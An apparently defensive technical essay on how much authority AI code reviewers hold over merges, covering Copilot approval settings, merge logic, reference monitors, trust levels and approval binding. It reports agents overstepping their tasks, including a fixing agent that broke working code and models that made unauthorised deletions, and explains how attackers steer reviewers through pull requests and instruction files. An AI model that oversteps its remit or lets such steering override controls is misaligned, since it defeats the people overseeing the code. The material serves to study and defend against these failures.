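Every pull request needs one person's approval, plus either the AI reviewer's or a second person's. If the reviewer objects or doesn't respond, the second person can approve instead. An attacker who sets R to true therefore still needs D and H. Setting R to false only forces the team to find a second person. During an outage, every change takes up two people's time. A very small team may not have two people available, and might reasonably choose a plain veto and accept that it fails open.

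Whichever rule a company chooses, it should record each override with the person's name, the code version and the reason. GitHub supports part of this. A team can turn on a setting that blocks a merge until someone has resolved every review comment, which makes a Copilot comment a weak veto. Microsoft's *Catching issues early and automating reviews with Copilot* suggests this setting as a way to encourage developers to read Copilot's feedback. Since August, the person who resolves a comment can mark it as "Addressed", "Won't fix" or "Incorrect".

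GitHub presents these labels as optional product feedback, so they don't amount to a security log. The team should also check who can resolve a comment, because an author who can do so can bypass the veto. Someone other than the authors should read a sample of the overrides, since a sudden rise in "Incorrect" labels could mean that the model has got worse or that somebody is manipulating it. If people override nearly every veto, the vetoes are in effect only comments.

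### Copilot's move from comments to approvals

GitHub's Copilot code review shows how a widely used reviewer can move between these degrees of authority. It accounts for more than one in five code reviews on the platform, according to GitHub's *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting*. For its first year or so, it could only comment. GitHub's documentation stated in August 2025 that Copilot "always" left a comment rather than an approval or a request for changes. Microsoft's *Using Copilot as a reviewer in GitHub.com*, a training page from the same period, describes Copilot's role as advisory and tells developers to rely on people for the final sign-off.

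On 1 September 2026, GitHub began including in every Copilot review an assessment of whether the pull request is ready to approve. According to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests*, this assessment alone doesn't count towards the merge requirements, so it is in effect a more prominent comment. GitHub also began letting administrators allow Copilot to submit an approval that does count.

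Copilot's approvals are off by default, and administrators control them at three levels. Enterprise administrators can keep approvals off for every organization or let each one decide. Organization administrators can turn them on or off everywhere, enable them for chosen repositories, or leave the decision to each repository. Repository administrators can turn approvals on or off and choose which file paths Copilot may approve. If the enterprise and the organization both delegate the decision, a single repository administrator can let Copilot approve changes rather than only comment on them. That administrator's account and these settings are then part of the repository's trusted computing base.

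GitHub dismisses Copilot's approval of a pull request if someone adds commits afterward, so an attacker can't get a harmless version approved and then add malicious code under the same approval. Dismissal doesn't help if the approved version is already malicious and has misled the reviewer. It also doesn't limit the number of attempts, since a person can request another review after each new version, and a team can have Copilot review every push automatically. A team that lets Copilot approve pull requests should watch for those that go through many rejected versions and have a person review them.

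GitHub's current documentation describes the same arrangement, still as a public preview that may change. It states that an approval from Copilot satisfies the requirement "the same way a teammate's approval would". By default, Copilot still only comments. The documentation describes an option to let Copilot approve changes but none to let it request them, so administrators can let it authorise merges but not veto them. This makes commercial sense, because an approval saves people work while a veto adds to it, but it skips the degrees of authority at which a compromised reviewer can do less harm.

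### One required approval or two

The effect of a Copilot approval depends on how many approvals the repository requires. If the example company requires one, its rule is D and H before it turns on Copilot's approvals, and D and (H or R) afterwards. Copilot's approval is then a sufficient approval, so an attacker who controls the verdict needs only to pass the tests. An outside contributor still can't merge the pull request, so somebody with write access, or an automatic process, has to do it. But a person who does so sees that the pull request has met its requirements, and they have no duty to read it.

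Even without an attacker, Copilot's approval is limited evidence that code is sound. According to the figures from Releasebot, Copilot found 57% of real issues on the Lite tier, 61% on Balanced and 67% on Max. The issues are mostly ordinary bugs, some of them minor, so the figures don't measure how well Copilot detects malicious code. They probably also overstate the share of bugs it finds, because GitHub estimated them by comparing Copilot's findings with issues that people or other agents had found, which excludes any issues that everyone missed.

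If the company requires two approvals, Copilot can supply only one of them. At least one person must approve, together with either Copilot or a second person:

merge = D and H and (R or S)

This is the rule that handles both hostile verdicts and silence. Whether it is an improvement depends on what the company required before. If the company required one person's approval and raises the number to two when it enables Copilot, a compromised reviewer leaves it with D and H, as before. If it already required two people's approval and keeps the number at two, the reviewer replaces one of them, and a compromised reviewer leaves only one human approval. A company that wants to keep its existing number of human approvals therefore has to add one to the requirement when it turns the feature on.

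When a developer asks Copilot's coding agent for a pull request, GitHub doesn't count that developer's approval towards the required number. This stops a single developer from both commissioning and approving a change. Since August, Copilot code review has given the coding agent's pull requests a full review, and the guide to Copilot's approvals lists no exception for them. If Copilot's approval does count on these pull requests, a repository that requires one approval could merge code that Copilot both wrote and approved, with no second person involved. A company should test whether it counts before relying on the rule.

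### File paths and code owners

A company could use the file path limits to let Copilot approve changes to some files, such as documentation, and require a person's approval for everything else. The rule is then D and (H or R) for the files Copilot can approve, and D and H for the rest. An attacker's best outcome is a change to one of Copilot's files that no person has approved, so the company should let Copilot approve only files where such a change would do little harm.

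A file's type or folder doesn't always show whether it is safe to let Copilot approve changes to it. AGENTS.md, REVIEW.md and the other instruction files that Copilot reads are in Markdown, the usual format for documentation. If the company lets Copilot approve all Markdown files, an attacker who manipulates one review could get new instructions merged, and these would affect later reviews as well. A "docs" folder can also be risky, because it is one of the places where GitHub looks for the file that assigns responsibility for code. The company should exclude all such files from what Copilot may approve, and test what happens when a pull request changes both permitted and excluded files.

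That file, CODEOWNERS, lists the people or teams responsible for each part of a repository. GitHub's *About code owners* explains that a team that requires approvals can also require one from an owner of the changed files, and that any one owner is enough. GitHub takes the list from the base branch, so a stranger can't change a file's owners in the same pull request that edits the file, although they can change Copilot's instructions that way.

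The page doesn't mention Copilot, but the published rules suggest how the two features combine. Owners must be users or teams with write access whom the company has named in the file. If Copilot isn't among them, its approval shouldn't satisfy the owner requirement. With O for an owner's approval and one approval required, the rule for an owned file would be

merge = D and O and (H or R)

For a file with an owner, the rule reduces to D and O, because an owner other than the author also counts as a person. Copilot's approval then adds nothing, and a compromised reviewer can't replace the owner. For a file without an owner, the rule is still D and (H or R). This is an inference rather than documented behaviour, so the company should try it on a test repository first.

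The owner rule can also fail without anyone noticing. GitHub skips a line of CODEOWNERS that contains a syntax error, and assigns no owner if the named person doesn't exist or lacks write access. The affected files then have no owner, and Copilot's approval may be enough for changes to them. GitHub highlights syntax errors when someone opens CODEOWNERS, and a company can check for them automatically. The company should also assign an owner to CODEOWNERS itself.

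Sensitive code may need more than one owner's approval. GitHub's *Required review by specific teams now available in rulesets* (2025) introduced a rule that requires a set number of approvals from a chosen team when a change touches files matching given patterns. GitHub's *Required reviewer rule is now generally available* (2026) gives the example of requiring two approvals from the security team for any change to authentication files. As long as no AI account belongs to that team, Copilot's decision should not affect whether the rule is satisfied.

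The effect of all these settings depends on whether the platform counts different kinds of approval together or separately. GitCode, another code-hosting platform, gives administrators this choice for code owners in its *Code Owners Review Settings*. One mode adds owners' approvals to everyone else's, and the other counts them separately. GitHub adds Copilot's approvals to those of teammates, so either can count toward the merge requirement. A company can make human approval mandatory by requiring approval from a named team of people, and can then let Copilot approve as well.

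## How advice becomes a decision in practice

The merge rules in the previous section treat a person's approval, H, as independent of the AI reviewer's verdict, R. In practice, a colleague who sees a clean review may approve the pull request because of it. Coding agents and scripts can act on reviews too. The reviewer can therefore determine what reaches the main copy, even though it only has permission to comment.

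### A person approves because the reviewer found nothing

When Anthropic's Code Review service finds no problems in a pull request, it posts a short comment confirming this. According to Anthropic, its reviews neither approve nor block pull requests. But the colleague who has to approve the change will probably see the comment and may spend less time on the code as a result.

This can make review more accurate but less secure. Suppose, as before, that a person working alone misses 20% of malicious changes and the reviewer misses 13%. With the reviewer's help, the person misses 5% of the malicious changes it flags and 80% of those it passes. Their overall miss rate is then 0.87 × 0.05 + 0.13 × 0.80, or about 15%, down from 20%. But an attacker who can get the reviewer to pass a malicious change will also get it past the person 80% of the time. The company's error figures would show the improvement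 but not the new weakness.

The 5% and 80% figures are invented, and there is little evidence on the real ones. In the closest experiment, *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024), researchers gave 29 developers small programs in which they had planted problems, from duplicated code to logic bugs. The developers wrote some reviews from scratch, started others from a review by GPT-4, and started the rest from a list of every planted problem, which the researchers falsely presented as an AI's work.

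GPT-4's reviews identified 42% of the planted problems on average. Developers who started from those reviews found a median of 50%, the same as when they worked alone. They kept 89% of GPT-4's points and mostly commented on the lines it had flagged. Developers given the complete list of planted problems usually reported all of them. In both conditions, developers added little to what they were given and saved no time. Tufano and colleagues suggest showing the AI review only after the person has submitted their own, which would keep H independent of R.

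The experiment was small, used a model that is now old and didn't include a review steered by an attacker. Newer work hasn't filled the gap. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) still supports its warning against over-trust with a controlled study that had the same findings, and *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) lists automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it, among the topics researchers should study in reviewers of AI-written code.

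Two other experiments suggest that people don't simply relax when they see an AI's work. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) reports a randomised trial at Meta in which reviews took longer when reviewers could see AI-written patches, apparently because they felt obliged to check them. Collapsing the patches removed the delay. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026) tracked developers' eyes and found that they looked longer at code labelled "AI-generated", though no more thoroughly. But people in both experiments had something to inspect, and a clean review gives them nothing to check.

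Developers' willingness to ignore AI comments does little to protect against a review that wrongly finds no problems. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) found that projects adopted 16.6% of code suggestions from AI agents, compared with 56.5% of those from people. But a developer who rejects most of an AI reviewer's comments can still trust it when it finds no problems, because that takes less work than acting on a comment.

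### A coding agent applies the comments

A team can have a coding agent fix whatever the reviewer reports. Cursor's *Bugbot Autofix* describes a reviewer that posts a preview of its fixes or, if the team prefers, pushes them to the branch with no interaction. The reviewer then affects the code as well as people's opinion of it.

Acting on an AI reviewer's advice can go wrong even without an attacker. Imbue's *How AI code review can make correct code worse* (2026) examines 15 tasks in which an agent had written code that passed every test. An AI reviewer raised issues in eight of them, mostly requests for more tests, and another agent acted on the comments. In one task, that agent went beyond the reviewer's request and broke working code.

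Longer comments made such overreach worse. The weaker of two fixing agents changed 46 lines on average when it saw full comments and 19 when it saw only a summary. In one task with full comments, it restructured eight files and broke all nine tests of the new feature. Telling the agent to fix an issue only when it was confident stopped the worst failures. The samples are small, and the average score across all tasks didn't change significantly.

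Letting the agent skip doubtful comments probably wouldn't stop an attacker, who can make the reviewer produce a comment that sounds reasonable. Having a person choose which comments the agent acts on is safer. In the workflow that Anthropic teaches, someone tags Claude on a review comment, and the thread records both the request and the change. GitHub's *Remediate Code Quality findings with agentic autofix* (2026) describes a similar workflow, in which a user assigns up to 25 findings to Copilot, which opens a pull request for a person to review and merge. The company should also require a new approval after an agent pushes a fix, because otherwise H refers to the code as it was before the fix.

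### A script merges when no comments are open

Teams can use an AI reviewer to block merges even if its vendor designed it to be advisory. Anthropic's Code Review always reports a neutral result to GitHub, so it can't block a merge through GitHub's own rules. But Anthropic also publishes machine-readable counts of findings at each severity, and explains how a team's script can use them to gate merges. Changing one line in a configuration file turns Qodex's AI reviewer from advisory to gating. A security team that reads only the vendor's description could miss either change.

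If the merge script still requires a person's approval, the AI reviewer's findings can block a change but can't approve it. If the script merges whenever the tests pass and no comments are open, an empty comment list counts as approval, even when it is empty because the reviewer crashed or hasn't finished. The script should therefore require a completed review of the exact version it is about to merge, although this doesn't help if the review is wrong.

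The part of a review that the script reads also matters. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) gave Anthropic's models patches that looked plausible but were wrong. At the high effort setting, the Haiku model accepted 28 of them, and in 16 of those reviews it had named the defect. A script that read only the verdict would merge all 28, though a person who read the comments could catch 16 of them.

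GitHub's Code Quality product keeps the model's findings separate from those of CodeQL, a scanner that follows fixed rules. Both appear as comments on the pull request, but GitHub says the merge block depends on the severity of the CodeQL findings, and someone must fix or dismiss each one severe enough to trigger it. This keeps the model's opinion out of the rule, provided that no AI agent has permission to dismiss findings.

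### A sound rule that relies on a model's claims

A team may try to avoid these problems by having a model gather the facts while ordinary code makes the decision. Suppose the company scores each pull request for safety and merges it without a person's approval if it scores at least 80. Every pull request starts with 40 points, and the code adds or subtracts points based on four facts. The rule is deterministic, and any change that scores at least 80 on true facts is low-risk.

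A stranger now submits a change that weakens the login code, adds an unknown library, has no tests and sends data to an outside address. The true score is 40 − 50 = −10. But the stranger has steered the model that extracts the facts:

| Fact | Points if true | Model's claim | Company's own check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the login code alone | +20 | True | False, from the list of changed files |
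| Adds no library | +20 | True | False, from the dependency list |
| Tests cover every changed line | +20 | True | False, from the test server |
| Sends data to a new address | −50 | False | None available |
| Score, including the starting 40 | | 100 | 40 |

The code adds up the model's claims correctly, gets 100 and merges the change. Anyone who audits the code will find nothing wrong with it.

hexisteme (2026), in *If an LLM Extracts the Inputs, Is Your Deterministic Score Really Deterministic?*, describes this failure in a pipeline that rated candidates for adoption, such as software libraries. One candidate scored 94 out of 100 on the strength of nine unverified claims from the web and one verified fact. The pipeline had required a minimum number of verified facts, but it didn't check which values had produced the score.

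The remedy is that unverified input may lower a score but never raise it. In the example, the company awards points only for facts that its own code has established, and it subtracts points for bad news from any source. If v is the score from verified facts and p is the total of the penalties that the model reports, then

score = v − p, where p is never negative.

An attacker who controls the model can at best reduce p to zero, which leaves a score of v. Here v is 40, so the pull request goes to a person. If the model reports the outside address, the score falls to −10 even though nobody has verified the report. The model now has something like a veto on automatic merging, and a hostile model can only create more work for people.

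The remedy fails if a pull request starts with enough points to pass. If the score started at 100 and could only lose points to penalties, the model couldn't raise it, but a model that reported nothing would let everything through. The verified facts must be enough to justify the merge on their own. The checks must also read the source directly. hexisteme points out that confirming which website a value came from doesn't show that the model copied it accurately, and recommends fetching the page again independently.

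Model-supplied facts are unreliable even without an attack. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), a model sorted agents' tools into categories such as deleting or spending, so that fixed rules could allow or block each category. In a simulation, a rule that should have blocked a whole category missed 14% of the tools in it. Sending the model's low-confidence answers to the user reduced this only to 11%, because the model was confident in many of its errors.

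A second model is unlikely to catch a false assurance. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) gave model-based security auditors false notes about the code under review. The auditors tended to check alarms against the code but accept assurances, even though they read the relevant lines correctly when they looked.

Some commercial reviewers don't follow the remedy. Adapt's check passes a pull request if the model's confidence score is at least 3 out of 5, so the decision depends only on the model's opinion. Qodex blocks a merge only for findings it has verified. This should reduce false alarms, but a suspected attack that Qodex can't confirm doesn't stop the merge.

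### The study of 1,053 testers

The case for keeping an AI reviewer advisory depends on whether the person making the decision is a reasonable safeguard. In August 2026, Anthropic published a study that casts doubt on that safeguard for the common decision of whether to let a coding agent run a command. The company was about to make auto mode the default in Claude Code. In that mode, a classifier judges commands in place of the user.

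A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it was measuring. They worked in a test environment and approved or refused an agent's requests. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The dangerous command did not run, even if the tester approved it.

The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a person approved, while people blocked six that the classifier allowed. The other combinations follow by subtraction:

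| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Letting either the person or the classifier block a command would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the classifier alone. People caught about 15% of the commands that the classifier caught but only 5% of those it missed, where a second check was most needed. However, six is a small number to draw conclusions from.

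Testers were also less likely to block a dangerous command later in a session. They blocked about 17% early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so these figures compare different people rather than track the same people over time, but the decline is consistent with approval fatigue.

Anthropic ran the study on its own product and used it to justify a decision about that product. The setting was artificial, and the testers had no stake in the code, so they may have been less careful than developers whose own files were at risk. Anthropic gives no false alarm rate, and a classifier that blocked every command would have scored 100%. The 89% measures the classifier's accuracy on openly dangerous commands. None of the commands tried to steer the classifier, so the study did not test its resistance to compromise.

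### Whether to replace the person or redesign the prompt

One reading of the study is that human approval is too weak to justify keeping the model advisory. If people stop only one dangerous command in seven, approval takes a lot of their time and adds very little safety. Anthropic's data from real use is consistent with this reading. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. This comparison is limited because users chose their own mode and a model graded the harm.

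The rival explanation is that the prompts are at fault. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, so they do push back on some decisions. A plan describes what the agent intends to do, while *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that most approval prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line. On this view, people would pay attention again if they had fewer decisions to make, at points where their judgement matters. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) supports this with a model of a reviewer who tires, in which sending every risky action to a person can be less safe than sending only some. That result comes from modelling rather than experiments on people.

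Users may reject a plan because they want a different feature, so the 39% doesn't show that they would notice a dangerous step in it.

Yan's experiment directly tested whether fewer prompts make people more careful. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised a simulated assistant that took 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. People who were asked to approve every action blocked 59.6% of those seven. In another group, a model allowed eight harmless actions and referred the other ten to the participants, including all seven overreaching ones. This group blocked 53.9% of the seven, so fewer prompts did not make people more careful. People who set their own rules in advance saw about 11 prompts each and blocked only about 40%. However, the session took about 11 minutes, which is hardly long enough for fatigue to set in.

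Even so, Yan's participants refused far more often than Anthropic's testers. The two tasks are too different to compare directly, but Yan's prompts explained each action in plain language, including the recipient or the amount of money. The information in a prompt may matter more than the number of prompts people see.

Better information isn't enough, because people who review whole pull requests also grow more lenient. Among the 400 repeat reviewers in *Habituation at the Gate*, the approval rate for agents' pull requests rose from 27.9% in the earliest tenth of their reviews to 42.4% in the latest tenth, while their comments on specific lines fell by 22%. Approval of human-written changes in the same repositories fell over the period. The agents' code may have improved, which would justify some of the rise.

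The evidence favours letting a model block routine commands, since a person who clicks through prompts adds almost no protection. It doesn't justify letting a model approve merges in a person's place, because Anthropic's study didn't test that. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. A company that relies on people for such decisions should tell them what each action would do, and occasionally plant a harmless test case to see whether they catch it.

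### The reversal test

A company can find out how much authority its reviewer has by replacing the reviewer's output with its opposite, keeping everything else the same, and seeing which outcomes change. It should do this on a copy of the repository, with a mix of harmless and deliberately flawed pull requests. The company changes clean reviews to objections and vice versa. If a rule scores extracted facts, the company reverses each one the model supplied. If a coding agent applies the reviewer's comments, the company substitutes a request for a change that nobody wants.

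If a flawed change merges when the reviewer's objection is replaced with a clean review, the reviewer can in effect authorise merges. It has a veto if replacing a clean review with an objection only holds the change up. If an altered review leads the coding agent to make an unwanted edit, the reviewer can write code through the agent.

Scripts and fixed rules need only a few runs, because they respond the same way each time. People need a larger experiment and a third condition with no AI review. A useful reviewer should affect people's decisions, because its objections should lead them to real bugs. The danger is that people miss more flawed changes after a false clean review than after no review. If the miss rate doubled from 20% to 40%, the company would need about 80 reviews in each condition to have a good chance of detecting the increase. Small teams won't manage that many, but they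 can instead have people submit their own verdict before they see the AI's.

Kellogg's *LLMs Are Not Security Mitigations* recommends using AI security reviews for passive monitoring, because an attacker can steer the reviews and their false alarms can stop a working system. The reversal test shows whether the monitoring is still passive. The company should repeat the test whenever it adds a script or agent that reads the reviews, since either can turn a comment into a decision without any change to the reviewer.

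## Keeping the decision outside the model

If the reversal test shows that an AI reviewer can authorise merges when the company only wanted its advice, the company has to move the decision to a mechanism that the model's output can't override.

### The reference monitor

A *reference monitor* is a mechanism that checks every attempt to use a protected resource and allows or refuses it. The idea comes from a 1972 planning study that James P. Anderson wrote for the US Air Force. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar, 2026) applies it to AI agents. Every attempt must pass through the monitor, the programs it restrains must be unable to tamper with it, and it must be small enough for people to verify completely.

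The merge rule in the example repository comes close. Every change passes through it, as long as nobody can write directly to the main copy or use an administrator's bypass. Its settings are stored on the hosting platform, where nothing in a pull request can change them, and a person can read all its conditions in a few minutes. The platform's own code is far too large for the company to verify, so it has to trust the platform's owner for that part.

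An AI reviewer meets none of the conditions. Shkolnikov (2026), in *Composable Trust for Language Models*, makes this point about the common practice of giving a model a list of prohibitions and expecting it to enforce them on itself. The model may overlook the list, or text it reads later can make it stop complying.

In *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, Jing (2026) told three commercial models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, to require explicit approval before any dangerous action, then ran each model on 150 cases five times. The models ran at temperature zero, which should make their output most repeatable, but repeated runs of the same case agreed only 48.7–71.3% of the time. Together the models permitted 78.1% of the dangerous actions. This headline figure is a worst case because it counts a request for confirmation as permission, since an agent working alone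 might confirm its own request.

The models in these measurements had only an instruction to restrain them. Jing's gate is a deterministic check, so its verdicts don't vary in this way.

### Deciding and enforcing

A reference monitor must decide whether the policy allows an action and ensure that only allowed actions happen. Jing gives these jobs to separate components. A planner drafts an action, a policy gate decides on it, an executor carries it out, and an auditor reviews the log afterwards. The executor holds the privileges but runs only what the gate has approved. The gate can allow an action, deny it or ask a person. If the person doesn't answer, it denies the action, so it fails closed.

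The gate needs a reliable way to pass its decision to the executor, which Jing's early versions lacked. An approval covered the request but not the contents of the file the request would run, so the file could change between approval and execution. In an end-to-end test, two of seven altered files deleted a decoy. After Jing made the executor compare the file's digital fingerprint with the one the gate had recorded, none of the seven ran. Another flaw let an agent reuse an approval.

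The implementation has 1,635 lines of Python and 17 policy rules, which is small enough to read in a day. Design review still missed all four of its known defects, which Jing found by running the benchmark. One had gone unnoticed because it made the gate look stricter than it should have been. A company that builds a small gate still has to test it with attacks before relying on it.

Jing also cites an industry warning that separation of duties fails when agents can approve one another's requests. The component that decides should therefore be ordinary code rather than a second agent.

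### One merge from proposal to log

Suppose the company uses this design for merging. A coding agent has written pull request 412, which corrects a date format, and a colleague has approved it.

1. The agent proposes to merge the pull request.
2. It submits the proposal as a typed request, a form with fixed fields for the operation, the pull request's number, the exact version of the code and the destination. The form has no space for an explanation, so the gate never has to interpret the agent's prose.
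3. The gate checks the request against the company's rules. It gets the test results from the test server, and the list of changed files and approvals from the hosting platform.
4. If the rules allow the merge, the gate can also ask the AI reviewer for an opinion. An objection sends the request to a second person. A favourable opinion changes nothing, because the rules have already allowed the merge.
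5. The gate decides. If it allows the merge, it issues an approval that names this version of the code, expires soon and works only once.
6. The executor, which is the only program with permission to merge, compares the approval with the current code. If they match, it merges the pull request and marks the approval as used. If someone has added a commit in the meantime, it refuses.
7. The gate and the executor record each step in a log that neither the agent nor the reviewer can change.

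An attacker who controls the agent can choose what to request but can't merge a change that the rules block. An attacker who controls the reviewer can't merge one either, because the reviewer's objections only bring in a second person.

The log needs testing as well. When two programs wrote to Jing's log at the same time, it lost 9.66% of the records, and with eight it lost 31.32%. Jing stopped the losses by letting only one program write at a time.

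### Authority that depends on the input channel

The gate in the example receives the agent's request but no information about whether a developer's instruction or a stranger's text led to it. To address this, Shkolnikov's design assigns each input a trust level based on the channel it arrives on. The operator's instructions have the highest level, followed by the user's request, then retrieved documents, then results from tools and the web. Ordinary code assigns these levels, and nothing in an input's text can raise them. The code takes the operation from the most trusted input and permits an outside action only if the inputs that control it reach a set trust level.

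A result that draws on several inputs gets the lowest level among them:

level of result = min(level of input 1, level of input 2, …)

In the example repository, the AI reviewer reads both the company's instructions and a stranger's pull request. Under this rule, its verdict has only the stranger's level of authority, however confident it sounds. If a merge requires a staff member's authority, the verdict isn't enough to approve it.

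The model's behaviour has no effect on these levels. Shkolnikov therefore argues that even a hostile supplier who has trained the model to evade the defences gains no authority to act. To prove this, Shkolnikov checked 8,729 combinations of inputs and found none in which a less trusted channel changed the operation or authorised an action. A mathematical step then extends the result to longer chains of inputs. The proof assumes that nobody has compromised the operator, the code that labels and checks the inputs, or the component that carries out actions.

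It also covers only actions, so a hostile supplier can still make the model write anything. Shkolnikov reduces this risk by labelling each piece of text with its trust level and having the model strip commands from less trusted text before it does the main task. Shkolnikov tested this part of the defence on only one model, the 26-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 4. The share of injected instructions the model resisted rose from 27% to 94%, while the quality of its ordinary answers fell by about 4%. It resisted 87% when attackers adapted to the defence, but that test used only 30 scenarios for each type of attacker.

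An AI reviewer's job is to produce the text of a review. The proof would stop a steered reviewer from merging a change, but it doesn't guarantee that the review is honest, so a colleague who reads a false clean review is no better protected than before.

### Fixed rules against a model that obeys the attacker

Aljumaily and colleagues measured what happens when a model follows injected instructions and only fixed rules can stop the attack. They gave two small open-weight models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-7B, 13 tasks with tools for jobs such as sending email and changing industrial settings. Some of the material the models read contained an attacker's instruction. A separate program checked whether each attack succeeded. They ran 156 attack episodes on each model for each defence.

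The strictest set of rules, labeled "task-bound permissions" in the table, allows only the calls needed for the user's current request. It also limits what the agent can send out after reading confidential data.

| Defence | 1.5B: attack proposed | 1.5B: attack carried out | 7B: attack proposed | 7B: attack carried out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | 66% | 86% | 86% |
| Warning in the prompt | 65% | 65% | 55% | 55% |
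| Marked untrusted text and a model-based detector | 12% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| List of permitted tools | 63% | 42% | 88% | 67% |
| Thorough checks on each tool's inputs | 67% | 9% | 81% | 22% |
| Task-bound permissions | 64% | 1% | 84% | 8% |

Task-bound permissions stopped nearly every attack, even though the models proposed the attacker's action most of the time. The effects of the warning and the detector depended much more on the model. On the larger model, no attack succeeded against the detector, which was better than the result for permissions, but the attacks were fixed in advance and not adapted to the detector.

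Aljumaily and colleagues used simulation to study more determined attackers. When an attacker fully controlled the simulated model, every defence that relied on a model failed in every episode. Task-bound permissions let through some unauthorised action in 23.1% of episodes, but never a severe one such as running a command or changing an industrial setting. The simulation also predicted that a persistent attacker would eventually defeat the detector even without full control of the model. That prediction is weaker, because it assumes that a model's defences wear down with repeated attempts, and the runs with the larger model contradicted it.

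The task-bound permissions matched the list of authorised actions that the scoring program used, so the rules' success was partly built in. A company has to write its rules without such a list, and it will leave gaps. In the simulation, average harm under a fully controlled model was 0.69 on a scale of 10 with complete rules, 1.62 when each rule had an 80% chance of being present, and 3.21 at 60%.

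The quality of the checks matters too. Of 33 working attack variants, the list of permitted tools would have let through 27, simple input checks 18, thorough checks 6 and task-bound permissions 1. A team with weak checks may believe it has moved the decision outside the model even though an attacker can still get most actions through.

Jing's results show that a layer beneath the gate can stop many attacks that the gate misses. Jing tested 117 attempts to disguise a forbidden command, and 98.3% succeeded when the agent could run commands directly. Simple rules on the text of the command cut the success rate to 43.6%, and the full approval system cut it to 30.8%. Adding an operating-system sandbox, which limits where a program can write, cut it to 7.7%.

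That last figure comes from a simulated sandbox. When Jing ran attacks against the real one, 5 of the 66 that gave a usable result had an effect, or 7.6%. The similar rates offer limited reassurance, because the simulation predicted none of those five. One of them deleted a file outside the permitted area without any warning. A direct comparison gives better evidence that the sandbox helps. Of 88 attacks, the sandbox stopped 45 that ran when it was switched off, and none ran only when it was on.

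The full system also blocked 6 of 54 legitimate tasks, or 11.1%. The gate had approved all of them, but the sandbox allowed writing in fewer places than the gate did. A company can avoid some of these failures by giving both layers the same boundaries.

### Valid permission and harmful use

A gate can work as designed and still allow harm. In *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary*, Leong (2026) built an external monitor for agents that can delete files. The monitor checks the signature on each stored record before the model reads it, and allows a deletion only within the area the agent's token covers.

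Leong ran 1,350 trials in a sandbox. In 750 of them the records were forged, altered, reused or unsigned, and the monitor rejected every one before calling a model. In the other 600, agents made 83 attempts to delete something outside their area, and all failed. Leong describes this as a test that the code works as designed. The checks are deterministic, so repeating them 750 times doesn't show how often they would stop an attacker who looks for new weaknesses. A separate set of 473 attacks exposed one flaw in the code, which Leong reports as patched.

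The monitor didn't prevent misuse within the permitted area. In 31 of 42 trials, an intermediary with a valid token got the agent to delete files that the token covered. This is Hardy's confused deputy again, although the permission was now as narrow as the token could make it. In the example repository, a manipulated agent could still ruin the documentation with a token that allows edits only to the "docs" folder.

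Leong's paper also shows that relying on a measured rate of model obedience is unsafe. In 14,294 trials on 29 model services, the average rate of unauthorised deletion was 1.21%, 12.9% or 20.2%, depending on which calls counted as deleting the protected files. An earlier version of the paper reported only the lowest figure. The current version corrects that and withdraws several other claims, but it comes without code or data, so outsiders can't check the monitor's results.

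### Binding an approval to its effect

Many systems have a person or a model approve an agent's riskier actions. Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) argue in *Approve What, Exactly?* that such an approval protects an action only if a compromised agent cannot produce the approval and the approval commits to exactly the action that runs.

They take the second condition from European payment rules, under which the code that a payer enters is valid only for one amount and one payee. An agent's approval should likewise cover every detail of the action. Their system puts a gateway, a program on a separate machine, between the agent and its tools. The gateway converts each proposed action into a standard form and computes a digital fingerprint of it. The user's phone signs that fingerprint. The gateway then runs the action it has stored, so anything the agent sends later makes no difference.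 In short, the gateway runs an action only if

fingerprint(action) = fingerprint in the signed approval,

and the approval is unexpired and unused. A change to any recipient, amount or file name changes the fingerprint, and the approval no longer fits.

Common software for building agents often lacks this protection. Kodathala and colleagues audited ten such products and could measure binding, meaning whether an approval applies only to the action approved, in eight. In four of those eight, someone could change the agent's action after the approver had agreed to it.

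Binding guarantees that the approved action is the one that runs, but the approver may have misunderstood it. Suppose an agent asks a colleague to approve a change to the login code and describes it as a spelling correction. If the colleague approves, the signature is valid and the fingerprint matches, so the system merges the login change even though the colleague thought it was a spelling correction. The approver therefore needs a description that trusted code generates from the request itself, such as the list of changed files.

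Kodathala and colleagues used an automated prover to check their protocol and several weaker ones. It confirmed that, in their protocol, an action runs only if the user approved that same action beforehand. This result depends on three assumptions: the user decides from the trusted description and ignores the agent's explanation, an attacker cannot register a phone in the user's name, and the approval page shows the same action that the phone signs. When the researchers dropped any one of these assumptions, the prover found an attack.

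The first assumption is about human behaviour, so a proof cannot establish it. In simulations with 609 attack cases, an approver who saw only the agent's false descriptions let through 54% of attacks. An approver who carefully compared the trusted description with the task let through 3%. But an approver who believed the agent's explanation whenever it appeared let through 54%, even with the trusted description on the same screen. Removing the explanation cut that approver's rate to 5%.

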